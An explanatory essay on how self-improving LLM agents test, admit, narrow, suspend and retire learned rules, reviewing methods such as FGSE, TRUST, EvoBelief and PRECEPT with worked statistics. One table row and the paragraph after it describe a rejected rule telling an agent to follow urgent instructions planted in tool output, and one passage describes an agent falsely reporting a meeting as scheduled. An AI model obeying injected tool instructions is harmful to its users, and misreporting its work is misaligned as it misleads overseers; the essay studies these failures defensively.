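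This label covers both misapplying guidance, which can be a false activation, and ignoring guidance that applies, which is a missed one, so the 10.0% is not a false-activation rate. The labels are also doubtful. The model gave this same label to 0.8% of the runs without a skill and described another 10.4% of them as successes guided by a skill. Both figures are labelling errors unless those agents had access to some other skill. Humans checked the system of labels but not these 528 comparisons.

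With a skill, failures in carrying out the work, such as a broken setup or the wrong output format, fell from 37.3% of runs to 23.5%, but failures from misused guidance or from limits such as time rose from 19 runs to 78. Overall success rose only from 59.1% to 61.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. A small average change can hide large gains on some tasks and large losses on others, so the results for each kind of test case need to stay separate.

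In-scope cases for the pin should therefore vary the details the agent might copy. Suppose the note records the first repository's exact command, which installs version 2.0. Another project also calls `bundle` but needs a fix introduced in version 2.4. The gate should fire there, and the agent should stay on version 2, but copying the command would still break the build.

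## Admitting, narrowing or rejecting a rule

The next step after testing is to admit the rule as written, narrow its condition or reject it. Many agents skip this step and store every lesson they write. Others store a lesson if it helps on the task it came from, but this check is too weak because it doesn't test the rule on other tasks. For example, "Pin this library at version 2" would pass if it fixed the build in the first repository, even if it were wrong for every other repository.

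Tang and colleagues studied an agent that stores lessons this freely. After each task, the agent wrote a lesson, and the researchers measured how that lesson changed scores on the original task, on tasks with the same underlying pattern, on tasks that looked similar but fell outside the lesson's scope, and on tasks the agent had already solved. Many lessons raised scores on tasks with the same pattern but lowered them on the look-alikes. Errors built up as the agent stored more lessons, especially when it kept every lesson that improved the original task.

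Narrowing a harmful lesson could often remove harm and keep some of the benefit. But the researchers tested the narrowed lessons on the same cases that had guided the rewriting, so the results probably overstate how well narrowing worked.

### Three sets of tests and three limits

Their remedy is a procedure called Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE). It writes each lesson in the four-field format of precondition, behaviour change, expected effect and verifier. It then adds the rule temporarily and runs the agent with and without it on 40 test cases, or probes:

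- **8 target probes** are in-scope tasks that differ from the original in wording, tools or details.
- **16 falsification probes** are tasks chosen to make the rule fail. They include near-miss cases, cases at the edge of the rule's condition, and solved tasks that resemble the original.
- **16 regression probes** come from an archive of tasks that the agent already solves.

FGSE uses a probe only if a program can score the result reliably. For each probe x, Δ(x) is the agent's score with the rule minus its score without it. FGSE then calculates:

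- G = the average of Δ(x) over the target probes
- P = the share of falsification probes where Δ(x) < 0 or the expected effect is missing
- D = the average of max(0, −Δ(x)) over the regression probes

It admits the rule if G is at least 3%, P is at most 5% and D is at most 1%. The maximum in D keeps gains on some old tasks from cancelling losses on others. If a rule fixes one old task and breaks another, the average change is zero, but D still counts the broken task in full.

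Taken literally, the second half of P's definition gives the wrong result in near-miss cases. One expected effect for the pin was that the build passes with version 2 and fails with the newest release. This effect should be missing in the unrelated repository, where version 3 works, so the formula counts the agent's correct choice of version 3 as a failure. The check makes sense only in cases where the rule fires.

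### Narrowing the condition once

If a rule reaches the limit for G but does too much harm, FGSE can narrow the rule's condition once. It first looks for a condition that separates the good results from the failures. For each candidate condition, it adds the share of good cases the condition would exclude to the share of failures it would still let through. FGSE narrows the rule only if the lowest total is small enough.

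Suppose the pin's condition is at first "the project uses this library", and the rule does well on ten probes and badly on four. Adding "and its build script calls `bundle`" might exclude all four failures, along with one of the ten good cases, a project that calls the function from a second script. The fraction of good cases lost plus the fraction of failures remaining would then be 1/10 + 0/4, or 0.1.

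The good cases can include falsification probes where the rule happened to do no harm. FGSE then penalizes a new condition for excluding those probes, even if they lie outside the rule's scope, so the narrowed condition may still be too wide.

Tang and colleagues describe three decisions in detail:

| Rule | Falsification failures | Regression damage | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a round-trip flight, select round-trip mode, fill in both dates and check both legs | 0 of 16 | 0.6% | Admit |
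| If a request mentions "reschedule", edit the existing calendar event | 3 of 16 | 2.7% | Narrow |
| The same rule with a narrower condition | 0 of 16 | 0.8% | Admit |
| If a tool's output contains an urgent instruction, follow it without checking the user's request | 5 of 16 | 4.9% | Reject |

The flight rule's condition was already precise, since it required the user to give the origin, the destination and both dates. The calendar rule, however, also fired when the user wanted a second event, a cancellation or a change to a reminder. Its new condition requires exactly one matching event and an explicit request to change that event's time. The narrower condition lowered the gain on target probes from 10.4 to 7.6 percentage points, which is 73% of the original gain.

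The last rule also helped on several target probes, but it made the agent obey instructions that an attacker had planted in a tool's output. FGSE found no condition that separated the helpful cases from the harmful ones well. The best total was 0.31, compared with 0.07 for the calendar rule.

### What the gate achieved

With DeepSeek-V3.1, FGSE solved 39.8% of tasks on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, and 78.8% on AppWorld. ACE, a method that keeps revising a playbook of lessons, solved 26.4% and 68.2% with the same model. When run with GPT-4o, another memory method, CER, came closer to FGSE on WebArena, solving 36.7% of tasks compared with FGSE's 39.2%. Only 3.6% of the rules FGSE admitted went on to reduce performance on held-out tasks, compared with 7.9% for ACE.

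These models are well behind the current ones. FGSE's best result on airline customer service was 48.7%. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 solved 89.5% of airline tasks on a newer version of that benchmark without learned memory. Strong models can still benefit. On the retail tasks, adding a learned memory and a system for tracking progress raised Opus 5's score from 72.4% to 87.9%.

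Tang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of FGSE one at a time:

| Version | WebArena tasks solved | Falsification failures | Regression damage | Harmful rules among those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FGSE | 39.8% | 5.0% | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| Free-form lessons | 35.6% | 16.7% | 4.8% | 11.3% |
| No target probes | 36.8% | 11.9% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| No falsification probes | 37.4% | 18.6% | 4.1% | 10.6% |
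| No regression probes | 38.2% | 8.9% | 5.2% | 8.1% |
| No narrowing | 37.1% | 6.4% | 1.8% | 4.4% |
| Language-model judge instead of a verifier | 36.7% | 13.8% | 3.9% | 9.4% |

Falsification and regression probes catch different faults, since removing either set mostly raises the kind of harm it measures. Narrowing mainly keeps useful rules from being rejected. Without it, FGSE rejects every rule that fails the first test, so fewer harmful rules should get through. The rate instead rose slightly, from 3.6% to 4.4%, which may be chance.

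In one run, FGSE considered 380 candidate rules and admitted 104. It rejected another 101 that had passed the threshold for G, the gain on target probes, but failed an average of 22.8% of their falsification probes. A gate that tested only G would have admitted all 101.

The admitted rules in that run had an average falsification failure rate of 1.28%, which doesn't fit the stated settings. With 16 probes, a single failure gives a rate of 6.25%, already above the 5% limit, so every admitted rule should have a rate of zero. Either this run used more probes or some rules were admitted despite exceeding the limit.

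### How much sixteen clean probes can show

With these settings, a 5% limit really means "no failures in 16". That is weak evidence of a failure rate below 5%. If a rule fails on a share q of such cases, it passes n independent probes with probability (1 − q)ⁿ:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing 16 probes | Chance of passing 59 probes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 55% |
| 2% | 72% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 5% |
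| 10% | 19% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 3% | Almost 0 |

A rule that fails 10% of the time, twice the limit, still passes 16 probes without a failure about one time in five. After 16 clean probes, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/16), or about 17%. The tester needs 59 clean probes to lower that bound to 5%.

The test also rejects good rules. A rule with a true failure rate of 2%, well within the limit, has a 28% chance of failing at least one of 16 probes and a 70% chance of failing at least one of 59. A larger test that allows some failures rejects fewer good rules. With 93 probes, the tester can allow one failure and still keep the bound at 5%. A rule with a 1% failure rate then passes 76% of the time, compared with 55% when the test uses 59 probes and allows no failures.

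Tang and colleagues describe a second version of the gate that applies the limits to confidence bounds instead of the measured rates. After n clean falsification probes, its upper bound on the failure rate is

q = 1 − [α / ((n + 1)H)]^(1/n)

where H is the number of candidate rules and α is the accepted chance of error. With one candidate, α = 5% and n = 16, the bound is about 31%, and reaching 5% takes 158 clean probes. This is more than 59 because the formula comes from a general inequality that also covers tests with some failures.

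The other two limits are much harder to meet in this version. The bound on regression damage includes a term that shrinks only as the number of probes grows. At the same α, with 16 probes and no damage, this term is 57%. The limit is 1%, and getting below it takes at least 862 probes. For the gain on eight target probes, the corresponding term is 246 percentage points, but the largest possible gain is 100 points, so no rule could pass. The experiments used the version with measured rates, so the mathematical guarantee doesn't cover their results.

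The guarantee also requires a random sample, and FGSE's falsification probes aren't one. FGSE picks the cases it ranks as most likely to expose a fault. With eight probes, this caught about twice as many bad rules as random selection. But the failure rate on these cases doesn't estimate the rate on ordinary ones. A tester could use hand-picked cases to find and repair faults, then draw a random sample for the final decision.

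More probes also require more agent runs. Testing one rule on forty probes, with and without the rule, takes 80 runs, which is a lot for a note about one broken build, and FGSE may propose three rules after a single task. For the pin, the tester can avoid most of these runs by checking only the gate on the user's repositories.

### Why a narrowed rule needs new probes

If the tester narrows a rule to exclude three failures and repeats the same 16 probes, the rule will probably pass, because the tester wrote the new condition to fit those probes. Suppose the calendar rule has five kinds of exception, each making up 6% of near-miss cases. The first test reveals three kinds, and the new condition excludes them. The rule still fails on the other two kinds, which make up 12% of near-miss cases, but the old probes contain neither. Sixteen new random probes would have an 87% chance of revealing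 at least one failure.

FGSE builds a new set of probes after narrowing, which helps if they differ from the old ones. Its guarantee holds only if the probes are fresh or H is increased to count every version of the rule that narrowing could have produced. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) uses separate tasks from the start, with "discovery tasks" for getting feedback to make a revision and "probe tasks" for comparing the old and new versions.

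Even with new probes, narrowing gives a bad rule a second chance to pass the test. A rule with a 10% failure rate has a 19% chance of passing the first test. If narrowing leaves that rate unchanged, the rule has a 34% chance of passing at least one of the two tests. FGSE allows only one narrowing pass, which keeps this chance from growing further.

### When an agent proposes many rules

The same problem arises when an agent tests many different rules. If it proposes three rules that each fail 10% of the time, the chance that at least one passes 16 probes is 46%. An agent that keeps proposing rules will eventually admit a bad one by chance.

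One response is to limit the chance of ever making a mistake. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) divides one error budget among all the changes an agent proposes and separates proposing changes from confirming them. For example, splitting a 5% budget equally over 30 rules leaves each with about 0.17%. The number of clean probes needed to show a failure rate below 5% then rises from 59 to 125. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) gives each successive change a smaller share, so changes can continue indefinitely. It runs the old and new versions on the same tasks with matched random seeds, and keeps the old version when the evidence is unclear.

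Another response is to limit the share of admitted changes that are bad. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, do this with a method called TRUST, which works like a series of bets. TRUST starts with a stake of 1 and compares the old and new versions of the agent on one task after another. The stake grows when the new version does better and shrinks when it does worse. TRUST admits the change once the stake reaches 1/α, where

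α = ρB(R + 1)

Here B is the remaining error budget, ρ is the fraction allotted to this change, and R is the number of changes admitted so far. With a budget of 0.3 spread evenly over 30 rounds, the first change needs a stake of 100. If TRUST admits it, the next needs only 50, because one mistake would then be half of the admitted changes rather than all of them. TRUST also requires stronger evidence when it reuses tasks from earlier rounds, since later proposals may have adapted to those tasks.

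A greedy gate admits any change that raises the score on validation tasks. Across three benchmarks and two models, 45.59% of the changes it admitted brought no improvement on held-out tasks, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. Two stricter gates, designed to avoid any mistake, admitted only three changes in all their runs.

However, the greedy gate raised final scores almost as much as TRUST did, by an average of 23.6 points compared with 24.8. The good changes it admitted evidently outweighed the bad ones. TRUST had a clearer advantage in stability. Its largest drop during a run averaged 0.05 points, compared with 5.0 for the greedy gate. TRUST also rejected most of the useful changes, admitting between 11% and 21% of them depending on the benchmark and model.

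TRUST does not test for false activation, though. In these experiments it guarded only against a loss of 10 points or more in the average score. A rule that broke one task in 20 and helped with none would be within that tolerance. To use the method on the pin, a developer would have to run it separately on near-miss cases with a much smaller tolerance.

### When chance looks like damage

A strict gate can also reject a rule for failures the rule didn't cause. Yu and colleagues selected tasks that an agent had solved on every attempt, then ran the agent on them again with the same memory. It failed at least once on 25.9% of them.

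If each task got four attempts, the usual number in that study, this corresponds to a failure rate of about 7% per attempt. Sixteen regression tasks, run once each, would then all succeed only 30% of the time. A gate that allows no failures would reject a rule 70% of the time even if the rule had no effect. FGSE reduces this problem by repeating runs and using the same random seeds with and without the rule where the software allows it.

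Memory updates that passed Yu and colleagues' own gate broke only 9.5% of the reliably solved tasks, but this figure is low partly because the gate had used those tasks to choose the updates. In one run, the researchers recorded the gate's verdicts without enforcing them. On a small set of 10 to 14 tasks, two of the three updates seemed to lower success, by 10.4 and 6.2 points. But on 86 held-out tasks, the memory scored at least 14.5 points above its starting level after each of the three updates. A regression set this small can therefore block useful updates.

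### Leaving the decision to a person

Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Gym*, give the final decision to an expert in the agent's subject. Their framework, from Google Cloud, leaves the agent unchanged and uses learned rules to correct its output. In a demonstration with invoices, a new rule goes through these steps:

1. The expert describes an error in ordinary language, and a language model drafts a rule with conditions that a program can check, such as the vendor's name.
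2. The program checks the rule's format and whether its conditions match the invoice under review, the target. If they don't, the model broadens them.
3. The program applies the conditions to a sample of other invoices and counts the "collateral" matches and the safe non-matches.
4. If there are collateral matches, the model adds a condition, such as a range of amounts or a type of service, and the checks start again.
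5. After at most three rounds, the expert sees the rule, with a warning if collateral matches remain, and can approve it or ask for changes.

An approved rule carries a record of who approved it and when, which cases it was meant for, and which section of the business rules it relates to. The software also backs up the set of rules before changing it. If the rule causes trouble later, somebody can trace the decision and restore the earlier set.

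The matching doesn't use a language model, so the program can check a rule against thousands of past cases with little compute. But it only counts where the rule would fire and doesn't measure whether firing there is right. Suppose an expert reviews the pin in the first repository and the sample includes another project that calls `bundle`. The program would count that project as collateral, and the model might add the first repository's name to the condition. The agent would then break the other project's build. The expert could prevent this by labeling each collateral match as right or wrong before the model tightens the rule.

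These checks establish that a rule has a valid format and matches the intended case, but its correction may still be wrong. The paper's claim that they guarantee a rule's correctness is therefore too strong. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues also give no figures on how well the approved rules work, so the value of the expert's approval is unmeasured.

### When no program can check the result

FGSE depends on verifiers such as software tests and database checks, but many rules concern things that no program can score, such as the tone of an email. Another type of gate takes less work to run because it examines only the rule and the evidence behind it. *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026) checks that a lesson has the right format, that evidence supports it and that it doesn't override fixed policies. It also limits the lesson to one family of tasks unless wider use has explicit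 support. The paper acknowledges that this isn't full regression testing. A well-formatted note about the pin could pass, since a real build failure supports it.

A language model can judge the results instead, but FGSE's ablation suggests that this removes much of the protection against harmful rules. With a judge in place of the verifiers, 9.4% of admitted rules were harmful, nearly as many as with no falsification probes (10.6%). A judge may accept a plausible account of a task that failed. For example, if the agent leaves out the participants but reports that it has scheduled a meeting, the judge has to check the calendar to find the error.

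People can measure a judge's errors and allow for them. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, first compare the judge with a small set of human labels. This gives an estimate of t, the share of real failures that the judge flags, and f, the share of successes that it flags by mistake. If the limit on the true failure rate is a, the matching limit on the rate that the judge reports is

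a′ = f + (t − f)a

With t = 90%, f = 10% and a = 5%, the limit is 14%. The method then lowers it to allow for uncertainty in t and f. If the human labels cover 20 failures and 80 successes, and the judge scores another 1,000 cases, the limit drops to about 8.4%. But this judge flags 10% of successes, so the method would normally reject even a perfect rule.

More labels would help, but it may be better to use the human labels directly. Feng and colleagues derive a condition under which adding the judge makes it easier to approve a good system. For a rule with a true failure rate of 2% and a limit of 5%, a judge that catches 90% of failures doesn't meet the condition even if it wrongly flags only 1% of successes. A judge that makes far fewer errors would meet it, but the judge has to be even more accurate if the limit is looser or the rule fails less often.

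Some tests can be run without judging the quality of the agent's work. In a near-miss case, the tester only has to check that the rule leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. For instance, if a user asks for shorter emails to colleagues, the agent's letters to customers should stay about as long as before, and a program can measure their length. The user can then judge a few of the emails to colleagues, where the rule is supposed to make a difference.

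## Suspending and restoring a rule when evidence turns against it

A rule can pass every test when the agent admits it and still start failing a month later. The agent can then narrow the rule's condition, suspend the rule while keeping its record, or revoke it. It risks losing a good rule over a few chance failures if it acts too early, and letting a bad rule keep doing damage if it acts too late.

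Suppose somebody publishes a plug-in that adds `bundle` to version 3 of the library. A project with the plug-in builds on version 3 without trouble, but the pin's written condition still holds there because the newest release itself lacks the function. The condition is therefore incomplete. Version 3.1 is an easier case, because a gate that checks the written condition already stops the pin from being applied.

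### How a rule earns and loses authority

EvoBelief, the system that writes claims in the form C ∧ A ⇒ Y, also has rules for what happens to a claim after each new observation. Wang and colleagues separate a claim's existence from its authority, meaning its permission to influence predictions and plans. A new claim has no authority. To gain authority across tasks, it needs support from at least two episodes involving different objects, and at least one of those observations must be independent of any decision the claim influenced. The event that suggested the claim is never enough alone. All readings from one experimental design count as a single test, so extending an experiment doesn't add to the count.

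An observation can support a claim, contradict it or be inconclusive. It is inconclusive if the condition was not observed to hold, or if the outcome was missing or ambiguous. In ALFWorld, rules changed 1,115 of the agent's decisions across four settings. The predicted effect fully appeared in 907 cases. Another 199 were inconclusive because the agent went to a container expecting to see its contents and found it closed. The system also ignores errors from its own software, such as a lost connection or a command it failed to parse.

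When a counterexample arrives, EvoBelief takes these steps:

1. It narrows the claim to the situations that the remaining evidence supports.
2. It checks whether that evidence still meets the standard for authority.
3. If not, it demotes the claim, which stops influencing decisions but keeps its evidence, so later support can restore it.
4. It retires the claim only if repeated counterexamples leave it with no support at all.

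Suppose the pin's claim rests on two broken builds in different projects. After the plug-in appears, the agent narrows the condition to projects without it. One build log shows that the plug-in was absent, but the other doesn't list the installed plug-ins. Only one build now clearly supports the narrowed claim, so the agent suspends it until another build breaks in the same way. Because the agent kept the record instead of deleting it, it can restore the claim without starting again if the missing list is later found and shows the plug-in was absent.

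The standard works poorly for rules with a small scope. If only one project calls `bundle`, there can never be support for the claim from two projects, and the agent will keep upgrading and breaking the build. For a rule limited to one project, it would make more sense to require support from two separate occasions and not from different objects.

### A change that nobody announces

Wang and colleagues tested this cycle with Claude Haiku 4.5 in MiniGrid, a simple grid world. The agent has to unlock a door, enter the next room and lift a box within 24 steps. Of the three keys, the red one matches the door's colour but never opens it. The blue key works for the first 20 episodes and the green key for the next 20, but the agent isn't told about the switch. Two of the three versions of the task add another unexpected requirement. In one, the agent can lift the box only with empty hands and the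 door closed. In the other, the key only unlocks the door, and the agent must then open it with empty hands.

The comparison agent used the same model and made predictions in the same way, but no learned rule could influence it. Each figure covers 60 episodes:

| Version | EvoBelief, before the switch | EvoBelief, after | No learned rules, before | No learned rules, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key switch only | 83.3% | 78.3% | 48.3% | 50.0% |
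| Closed door and empty hands | 61.7% | 95.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two-step door | 78.3% | 81.7% | 1.7% | 0% |

The jump from 61.7% to 95.0% doesn't mean the change helped. The agent spent many of the early episodes on experiments, and by episode 21 it probably only had to relearn which key to use. Averages over 20 episodes also hide the failures right after the switch.

One run shows those failures. In episode 5, an experiment gave authority to the rule that using the blue key opens the door. The rule left out the state of the door and was refuted in the same episode, and the system retired it within three decisions. A more specific rule, which required the door to be locked, followed in episode 6 and guided every plan up to episode 20. It then failed at the first decision of episodes 21 and 22. After the second failure, the system set aside the evidence from before the switch. The agent succeeded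 again in episode 24 by experimenting and using its own judgement, and in episode 26 an experiment confirmed a new rule for the green key.

Two failures therefore outweighed all of the old rule's successes over 15 episodes. This is reasonable in a simulation where the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that settings where actions have random effects would need statistical tests instead of simple counts.

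Wang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. Without active experiments, the agent solved 0.4% of episodes in the two harder versions, compared with 79.2% for the full system, because its rules never collected independent support. On another set of runs, the full system solved 69.6% of episodes. The agent solved 57.1% when it could learn rules but never carry out the plans based on them. It solved 68.3% when the standard for authority was removed, so that a rule could take effect after its first support, which they report as a null result.

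None of these variants kept using a rule after it had failed, so the ablations don't measure the value of suspension directly. The experiment doesn't test restoration either, because the switch happens only once in each run and the blue key never starts working again.

### How many failures are enough

When results vary by chance, the agent has to estimate how much more likely a run of failures would be if the rule had become less reliable. Suppose a rule used to work 90% of the time and a change may have lowered this to 20%. The chance of three failures in a row is 0.1³, or 0.001, at the old rate and 0.8³, or 0.512, at the new one. The failures are therefore 512 times as likely if the change has happened.

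The agent must combine this ratio with the probability of the change before the failures. If that probability was 1%, the three failures raise the odds from 1:99 to 512:99, a probability of about 84%. If it was 0.1%, they raise it to only about 34%.

The ratio of 512 also assumes that the failures are independent. If one server outage caused all three, they count as one failure, so the ratio is 8 and the 1% rises to only about 7%. Counting failures from separate sessions, as EvoBelief did after the key switch, reduces this problem.

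PRECEPT, the system that stores rules under exact keys, uses a simpler test. Shahmansoori describes giving each rule a confidence score that halves after a failure and rises by 0.25 after a success, up to a maximum of 1. A separate counter tracks consecutive failures. PRECEPT permanently deletes a rule after two failures in a row, and any success resets the counter.

For a rule that fails with probability q on each use, the average number of uses before r failures in a row is (1 − q^r) / [(1 − q)q^r]. This gives the following waiting times:

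| Failures in a row before the rule stops | A rule that works 90% of the time | A rule that works 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 uses | 2.8 uses |
| 3 | 1,110 uses | 4.8 uses |

Waiting for a third failure means using a bad rule about two more times, but it makes losing a good one ten times rarer. The better threshold depends on how much harm the failures do. Suspension makes an early threshold easier to accept, because after a false alarm the agent only has to retest the rule, not relearn it.

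Shahmansoori also argues that a stale rule persists with probability at most (1 − d)^θ, where d is the chance of detecting each failure and θ is the threshold. With d = 95% and θ = 2, the bound is 0.25%. But that is the chance of missing both failures, and the system must detect both to delete the rule, so the rule's chance of surviving two failures is 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8%. The original formula also implies that a higher threshold removes stale rules faster, when requiring more detections would slow their removal.

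In the test where the correct answers changed after training, PRECEPT's exact rules were at first a handicap. These are the shares of shipping tasks that each system got right on the first attempt:

| Encounter after the change | PRECEPT | ExpeL | Full Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 28.3% | 35.7% | 40.0% |
| Second | 72.7% | 53.3% | 43.7% |
| Third | 75.8% | 65.8% | 64.3% |
| Fourth | 83.3% | 77.1% | 43.8% |

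PRECEPT recovered fastest, which fits the idea that deleting bad rules helps, but ExpeL finished close behind without an equivalent way to invalidate rules. The confidence intervals for the fourth encounter extend about 30 points either way, so the final gap between the two could easily be due to chance.

### Why a lifetime average reacts slowly

A count of consecutive failures ignores older results, but a lifetime average can hide a recent change behind a long record of success. For example, a rule might have 18 successes and 2 early failures, then fail 5 times in a row. With a uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely, the estimated success rate after s successes in n uses is (s + 1)/(n + 2). This gives 19/27, or 0.70, over the rule's lifetime, but 4/10, or 0.40, over the last eight uses, which include 3 successes.

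*SkillForge* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) manages a library of skills while reinforcement learning trains the model that uses them. It bases each skill's life cycle on its fitness, which is the lifetime success rate of episodes with that skill in the prompt. New skills are on trial for their first ten uses and then become active. An active skill becomes stable when its fitness reaches 0.7 and it has at least 30 uses. A stable skill returns to active if its fitness falls below 0.5. Only active skills can be retired, which happens when their fitness falls below 0.4.

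The gap between 0.7 and 0.5 keeps a skill from switching back and forth when its fitness hovers around one value. The system also can't retire a skill until it has been used at least 50 times if it was in the original library, or 20 times if a language model wrote it later by revising existing skills.

The policies respond very differently to the rule with 18 successes and 2 early failures if it only fails from then on:

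| Policy | Further failures before the rule stops |
|---|---|
| PRECEPT | 2 |
| Estimate from the last eight uses falls below 0.5 | 5 |
| Lifetime estimate falls below 0.5 | 17 |
| SkillForge, revised skill | 26 |
| SkillForge, original skill | 30 |

The window of eight uses seems a good compromise. A rule that still works 90% of the time would fail five or more times in only about 0.04% of such windows. The best length depends on how often the agent uses the rule, because eight uses of a rule needed twice a year would take four years.

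Ge and colleagues examined 318 skill retirements from earlier training runs and found that 57.2% of the skills had been stable first. On average, fitness peaked at 0.67 and had fallen by 0.28 at retirement. They call this "delayed obsolescence" and attribute it to the model outgrowing skills that used to help. Part of the fall may be due to chance, because the peak of a noisy average tends to overstate a skill's value, especially after only a few uses.

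Retirement made a small difference to the results. With it, the trained agent solved 92.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 78.4% of tasks in the simulated shop WebShop. Without retirement or a limit on the library's size, the figures were 91.4% and 75.9%. Varying the retirement threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 changed the ALFWorld result by at most 1.4 points. Each version had only one training run, so differences this small are weak evidence.

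### When a failure is not counterevidence

Better counting doesn't help if the agent misreads what it counts. Wang and colleagues saw this problem in Plant Nutrients, a set of simulated experiments in which the agent must discover which soil nutrients make a seed grow. In the first version of their test, the agent found the right rule in every task at the normal difficulty but completed none of the tasks.

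One reason was that the system had retired a correct rule after nothing grew in soil with the right nutrients. Growth also requires a seed, and the simulation doesn't show whether a patch of soil has one, so a patch without a seed looked like a counterexample.

The revised system counts a lack of growth as evidence against a rule only after the agent has planted a seed, set the nutrients and waited for a fixed time. In the next test, it deferred 35 observations that the first version would have counted against a rule. The agent completed 75% of the normal tasks and 83% of the harder ones. Other repairs contributed to these results, including making the agent follow the rule through the whole planting process.

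A coding agent can make the same mistake. If a build on version 2 fails because the disk is full, the failure is not evidence for or against the pin. A successful build on version 3 is not a counterexample either if the agent skipped the step that calls `bundle`. Before counting a result against a rule, the agent needs to check that the rule's condition held, that it carried out the rule's action, and that the predicted effect could have appeared.

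PRECEPT's reliability scores for supplied documents and for its own experience show another way to misread evidence. The documents start with a Beta(5,5) distribution, equivalent to five past successes and five failures, which gives a reliability of 0.5. The system's own experience starts with Beta(5,3), or 0.625. When the two disagree, Shahmansoori's resolution procedure picks one, then adds a success to its record and a failure to the other's.

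In a test with deliberately wrong documents, PRECEPT recorded 73 to 472 disagreements per run and resolved every one against the documents. Their reliability scores fell to between 0.01 and 0.06, which fits the counting rule, since 5/(10 + 73) is 0.06 and 5/(10 + 472) is 0.01. But a source can win a dispute and still be wrong. If the system resolves the first few disputes wrongly, it will give the wrong source more weight in later ones. Because every document in the test was wrong, the test couldn't show whether PRECEPT would also discard good advice. Updating the scores only after checking each answer against the actual result would keep early mistakes from reinforcing themselves.

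### Evidence that a rule hides

The agent's actions also determine what evidence it gets. While the pin is active, the agent never installs a newer release, so it can't discover that the newer release would work. The passing builds on version 2 are not independent support for the pin, which is why EvoBelief records successes that result from using a rule but doesn't count them as independent support for that rule.

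Suspending the pin restores this evidence. The agent installs the newest release during its ordinary work, and if the build stops with an error about `bundle`, the claim gains support. Suspending other rules can cut off evidence. Suppose a rule requires the agent to clear a cache before running the tests, because this prevents false errors. When the agent suspends the rule, it stops clearing the cache and gets no new evidence about whether clearing it works. The rule can then stay suspended forever, even if the problem that caused its failures has gone away.

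An agent can avoid both problems by running experiments. Before running one, EvoBelief specifies which results would count for and against the claim. It also requires that different results would lead to different next actions and that no existing rule answers the question. For the pin, the agent could copy the repository, then install the newest release and run the build in the copy, where a failure would not harm the project.

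If the agent can't make a copy, it can leave the rule out on a small share of occasions, p. Suppose the world changes about once every N uses, leaving out a rule that the agent still needs costs M, and following a stale rule costs F each time. Between one change and the next, the total cost is roughly

NpM + F/p

The first term is the loss from needless trials, and the second is the loss from using the stale rule until a trial exposes it. The total is lowest when p = √(F/(NM)). In an invented case with 500 uses between changes, where a failed build wastes five minutes and each use of a stale pin wastes one, p is 2%, or one use in 50. The pin's written condition lets the agent do better by running a trial only when the maintainers publish a new release.

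With an error gate, the agent collects this evidence automatically because it always tries the task without the rule first. But a trial can't reveal a silent failure, such as the meeting stored without participants, unless the agent checks the result.

### Leaving rules out at random

Random trials can also measure how much a rule contributes, which its success rate can't. Suppose one skill raises success on a hard type of task from 10% to 35%, and another lowers success on an easy type from 95% to 80%. SkillForge would retire the helpful skill, because its fitness is below 0.4, and classify the harmful one as stable. It also gives the same credit to every skill in the prompt, so a useless skill can get credit for successes that a good one produced. Ge and colleagues report that a method that removes one skill at a time agreed with 93% of SkillForge's retirement decisions, so credit errors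 may be less common than this suggests.

Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measure each skill's contribution with a method called TrackRL. It relies on a type of training in which the model attempts each task several times. For every attempt, TrackRL decides at random which of the selected skills to include in the prompt. It then compares the success rates with and without each skill:

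d = c⁺/n⁺ − c⁻/n⁻

Here n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of attempts with and without the skill, and c⁺ and c⁻ are the numbers that succeeded. If 4 of 5 attempts succeed with the skill and 1 of 3 without it, d is 0.47. All the attempts concern the same task and the same version of the model, so using a skill mainly on easy tasks can't raise its d. Choosing each skill separately keeps the effect of one from being attributed to another.

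A skill's *utility* is a weighted average of these differences. Each comparison has a weight of n⁺n⁻/(n⁺ + n⁻), so a split of 5 and 3 counts for 1.9 and a split of 7 and 1 for only 0.9. Older comparisons gradually lose weight, because the skill's value changes as the model learns. TrackRL also records *mastery*, the success rate when it withholds a skill meant for a whole task. After a minimum number of comparisons, these two measures lead to different decisions:

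- If utility is below zero by more than a margin for uncertainty, TrackRL removes the skill as harmful and rejects similar ones in future.
- If utility is zero or negative and mastery is clearly high, it retires the skill because the model can manage alone. The system can write such a skill again if the model later forgets how to do the task.
- Otherwise it keeps the skill, unless the library is full.

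Zhu and colleagues report that TrackRL retired one skill at training step 39 because its utility stayed at zero while its mastery rose from 0.5 to 0.97. TrackRL removed another at step 91 after its utility reached −0.11. It kept a third throughout training, with a utility of 0.07 after 310 comparisons.

A small model trained with TrackRL solved 78.1% of familiar ALFWorld tasks with skills and 72.7% without them. When the system included or withheld all the retrieved skills together, the model solved only 61.7% with skills, which suggests that it matters to measure each skill separately. When the system never removed or retired a skill, the model solved 71.9% with skills but only 53.1% without them. Zhu and colleagues think that keeping every skill may leave the model dependent on outside help.

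TrackRL rarely removed a skill because of its careful tests for harm and mastery, though. Most removals happened because the library was full, and these required only a minimum number of comparisons and an estimated utility of zero or less, with no margin for uncertainty. A mildly useful skill can therefore be removed because of an unlucky estimate. TrackRL may also ban a harmless skill, because it repeats the harm test throughout training, which gives the skill many chances to fail by luck. The ban is permanent, so a skill that would suit a later version of the model can't return.

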